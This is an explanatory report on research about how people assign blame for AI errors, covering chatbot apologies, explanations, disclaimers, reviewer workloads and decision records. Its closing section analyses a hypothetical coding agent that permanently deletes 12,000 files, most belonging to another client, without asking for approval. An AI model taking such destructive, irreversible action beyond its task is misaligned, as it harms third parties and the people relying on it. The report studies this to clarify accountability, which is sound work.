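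People seem able to use details about who was involved in an error. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when they discussed who was responsible. But naming the developer may not be enough to shift blame to it. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha asked 1,153 people about AI systems that made hiring and hospital decisions. Around 40% mentioned the developer or the deployer when explaining how much they blamed the AI. These participants blamed the AI less than the others did, but they did not consistently blame the developer more. By contrast, Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a developer heavily when they knew it had neglected its safety tests, so a report should describe each company's conduct as well as naming it.

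Naming can also misdirect blame. If a shop's website names only the shop, customers may blame the shop for a fault in a model it could not have changed. In incident reports, staff who fear blame may be less willing to say what happened. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that advises investigators of patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because people associate it with blame. The researchers argue in response that nobody can understand an accident without discussing its causes. A report could address both concerns by listing the causes first and discussing separately who had a duty to prevent them.

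### Human-like names and apologies

Designers can remove human-like details that a system does not need, such as a vaccine algorithm's favourite film, with little downside. Doing so might also stop people from blaming the machine instead of its maker, as Mello and colleagues would expect, but the evidence that human-like design deflects blame from companies is weak.

A blanket ban on human-like design could do some harm, because some human-like features are useful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to false answers from AI. In one, Pak and colleagues found that a polite chatbot made users less susceptible to such answers.

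*Who's Sorry Now* cites earlier research in which robots kept people's trust better when they accepted responsibility for an error than when they blamed something else. This gives companies a commercial reason to let their chatbots apologise in the first person, even though a chatbot cannot compensate anyone or change how it was tested. A company could instead apologise in its own name and tell the customer what it will correct. It might lose some trust, but the customer would know who is responsible for keeping that promise.

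### Explanations and poisonous mushrooms

Many researchers hope that explanations from AI systems will make it easier to hold humans responsible, since they might reveal a developer's mistake or help a user notice a wrong answer. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) tested how explanations affect blame in two experiments on mushroom picking.

In the first study, 410 people looked at 15 photographs of mushrooms and decided which ones they would pick. An app called Forestly showed them whether its AI classified each mushroom as edible. About half saw only this answer. The others also saw a heat map of the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the AI, and similar pictures from its training data. All participants then imagined that they had followed the AI's advice and given a friend a mushroom that turned out to be poisonous. They rated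 from 1 to 7 how much they blamed the AI and themselves.

The second experiment used ten mushrooms and 501 new participants. This time, Leichtmann and colleagues tested the heat map and the example pictures separately, and added a heat map with labels for the features the AI had detected.

| Experiment | Explanation | Blame for the AI | Blame for oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 4.15 | 5.34 |
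| 1 | Heat map and example pictures | 3.72 | 5.53 |
| 2 | None | 4.72 | 4.61 |
| 2 | Heat map | 4.53 | 4.71 |
| 2 | Example pictures | 4.62 | 4.95 |
| 2 | Heat map with labels | 4.60 | 4.74 |

In the first experiment, participants who saw explanations blamed the AI 0.43 points less, a small but statistically significant difference, but did not blame themselves significantly more. In the second, no explanation significantly changed either rating after correction for multiple comparisons. Explanations may still reduce blame of the AI, because the uncertainty around each of the second experiment's results for the AI includes an effect as large as the first experiment's. The first experiment also combined two explanations that the second tested separately.

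The lower blame for the AI in the first experiment was not necessarily more accurate. If the explanation would have shown that the app was wrong, participants had more power to prevent the poisoning and should have blamed themselves more. But the story never described the explanation for the poisonous mushroom, so participants couldn't know whether it would have revealed the error. The first experiment did not ask about the developers, but in the second, people who blamed the AI less also tended to blame the developers less (a correlation of 0.63). An explanation that makes an app look well built could therefore reduce blame for its developers even if they had tested it badly.

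Leichtmann and colleagues also used the second experiment to study why people blame each party. They conclude that blame depends on whether people think someone should and could have prevented the harm, as the Path Model predicts. Participants' comments fit this conclusion: one wrote that they could have asked an expert about the mushroom, and another that "developers must check their app". The numerical evidence is weaker. Participants who thought they could have spotted the error blamed themselves more, but the correlation was only 0.17, and no rating scale measured obligation. The researchers also didn't vary anyone's obligation or ability, so they cannot show that either one caused the blame.

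Lima and colleagues come closer to testing whether explanations direct blame to those responsible. In their first study, an AI rejected a job applicant, Taylor. It either gave no reason or explained that she lacked experience or that she was a woman. Across their three studies, ordinary explanations did not change how much people blamed anyone. Discriminatory explanations made people blame the developer more and, to a lesser degree, the company or hospital that used the AI, but had almost no effect on blame for the AI. A good explanation should allow people to respond to evidence of wrongdoing, as these participants did.

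Real systems seldom reveal discrimination so plainly. Lima and colleagues warn that developers control what an explanation contains and could leave out whatever would attract blame. Explanations can also mislead users. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, while links to sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers. An explanation may only make an answer sound complete, without letting users check it the way a source would.

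### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

A disclaimer is the easiest measure to adopt. ChatGPT has one, which warns that it "can make mistakes" and that users should check important information. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) object in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* that this moves the burden of checking onto users, even though the product is designed to sound confident.

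Many users seem to accept responsibility for checking but often don't do it. In F-Secure's *Consumer AI Survey April 2026*, 89.5% of respondents said that checking was fully or partly their responsibility, but 70.1% checked only sometimes, rarely or never. F-Secure sells security software, so it has some interest in finding that users are careless. Still, if these figures are roughly right, a company that relies on a disclaimer can expect most of its users not to check regularly.

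Disclaimers do little to change this. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, then showed them advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, that disagreed with their diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. They were already sceptical, which left little room for a warning to have an effect, and the cases had no clearly wrong answer for them to notice.

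In another experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with AI advice. A disclaimer and two other measures each made people rely less on bad advice in at least some conditions, but generally did not help them tell good advice from bad. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that users may stop noticing a warning they see all the time, or take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

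Disclaimers are easier to justify when users have professional duties. A lawyer must check the authorities cited in a court filing, whoever drafted it, and can find out in a few minutes whether a case exists. Maitra and colleagues accept that courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited cases an AI had made up. The disclaimer reminds lawyers of a duty they can easily carry out. Even so, Blanchard and colleagues report that a public database had recorded 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026.

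A bereaved traveller asking an airline's chatbot about refunds has no such duty, and may not know where else to look. A disclaimer leaves the customer to check the chatbot's answers, which the airline could do better. Companies also undercut their own warnings when they advertise a product as reliable. DoNotPay paid a $193,000 penalty in the United States for marketing its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer.

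Specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people caught more errors in three different tasks after reading where the AI tended to fail. A warning that a chatbot often gets refund deadlines wrong, with a link to the policy, would give customers some power to protect themselves. It would also be evidence that the company knew about the problem, which may be why companies prefer vague warnings.

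### Giving overseers a real chance

People who have a professional duty may not be able to carry it out. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning when the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions.

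A deployer that makes someone responsible for catching an AI's errors should therefore give that person:

- enough time to examine each case
- information about where the system tends to fail, and access to the evidence behind its output
- authority to overrule or stop it without a penalty for slowing down the work.

The deployer could also plant errors, as the researchers did, and see how many its reviewers catch. If good reviewers miss most of them, the deployer knows that its safeguard does not work, and it would be unfair to blame the next reviewer who misses an error.

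People hold overseers more responsible for a mistake if they had authority, which is fair when they could use it. But people do this even when the overseers had no time to use their authority. A company could exploit this by appointing a reviewer, giving them 500 cases a day and blaming them when something goes wrong. To prevent this, the company should have to disclose the reviewer's workload along with their name.

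### Recording who decided what

It is often hard to tell who made a decision inside a company. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) observe in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* that accountability for chatbots is spread among executives and system designers. A record made at the time of each decision could show who saw the test results, who approved the release and which risks they accepted.

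Contracts currently assign much of the responsibility for AI coding tools' errors, mostly to the user. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) analysed 14 policy documents covering nine tools. The companies usually give users the rights to the code and make them responsible for checking it. OpenAI's terms, for example, require users to evaluate its output for accuracy. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. Treude thinks this arrangement made sense when the tools only suggested code, but fits less well now that agents make long series of changes with little supervision. He also notes that developers who use the tools rarely see these duties in the product itself.

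In a proposal for research, Treude suggests recording separately who started an action, who approved the plan, who or what executed it, and who put the result into use. The record would include the prompts, the model version and each command the agent gave to other software. This would help users meet their existing duties under the contracts. Treude did not test whether such records change whom people blame.

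Records have drawbacks too. Prompts can contain confidential information, and storing them risks exposing it. A company that controls its own records can also choose which ones to release. And if a log details an engineer's clicks but omits the manager who set the deadline, the engineer would look like the only decision-maker. When Amazon's coding tool Kiro was involved in an outage, for example, the target for staff to use AI was as relevant as the engineer's permissions.

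### Reading complaints for what failed

Killoran and Park suggest treating public blame as information about what went wrong. For example, *Users Need to Know When They're Doing Factual Research*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, complains that ChatGPT confused two events and drew wrong conclusions about the user's account. Its main point is that people often don't notice when a creative conversation has turned into factual research, and that the standard disclaimer does not describe this risk.

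A user's post that identifies when a warning might help is more useful than a complaint that ChatGPT is unreliable. OpenAI could, for example, test a warning that appears only when a conversation turns to facts. But one post cannot show how common the problem is, and a company that only counts complaints may find it easier to calm customers with a nicer apology than to fix the fault.

### A coding agent deletes a client's data

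The data loss story in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* shows how these measures could work together. In the story, an AI agent working on a restaurant's website deleted a neighbouring shop's data. The agent assumed order data more than a week old was irrelevant, because restaurants must resolve delivery complaints within two days.

The researchers decided in advance what each party should and could have done. In their answer key, the AI company could easily have made the agent ask before deleting files, but had no obligation to check who owned the data. This view of the company's obligations seems too narrow, because a duty to ask before permanently deleting something does not depend on knowing who owns it.

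To separate the developer from the deployer, suppose instead that a small web agency looks after both websites on one server and uses a coding agent built by another company. An agency employee asks the agent to fix the restaurant's site, and the agent deletes the shop's orders.

| Party | What it owed | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the agent for harmful deletions and tell customers what it found | Make the agent ask first, or move files to a folder from which people can recover them |
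| Deployer (the agency) | Protect its clients' data and supervise its staff | Keep backups, label the files and give the agent access only to the restaurant's site |
| User (the employee) | Follow the agency's rules and read requests before approving them | Tell the agent that the server also held the shop's data |

Without a record, the shop owner would know only that the agency's employee had used an AI and the data had disappeared. The employee and the agent would be the obvious culprits. A useful record might look like this, with invented details:

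| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 January | The developer's testers report that the agent deleted files still in use in 3 of 200 trials. The head of product approves its release with "ask before deleting" switched on. |
| 3 March | The agency's operations manager switches this setting off for all staff, to save time. |
| 9 June, 09:02 | The employee asks the agent to fix the restaurant's website. |
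| 9 June, 09:05 | The agent permanently deletes 12,000 files, 11,400 of them from the shop. Nobody receives a request to approve this. |

Given this record, most of the blame should go to the agency, particularly the manager who removed the safeguard. Blame would shift towards the developer if it had sold the agent with the setting off or hidden the test results from its customers. Who must compensate the shop would still depend on liability rules and contracts.

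The agent could also record why it deleted the files. But a language model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, so the commands it ran are better evidence.

If the setting had been on, the employee's blame would depend on what the screen showed. She would deserve a lot of blame if she had approved a request that named the agent's developer and warned that 11,400 of the files belonged to another client and that the last backup was 40 days old. She would deserve much less if the screen had only asked, "Free up space to speed up your site?" The record should therefore include the exact request as well as her click.

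People who approve fifty harmless actions a day will probably approve the harmful one out of habit, so the agent should ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo. The developer can also reduce the number of such actions. If the agent had moved the files to a folder that kept them for 30 days, the agency could have restored the shop's orders that morning.
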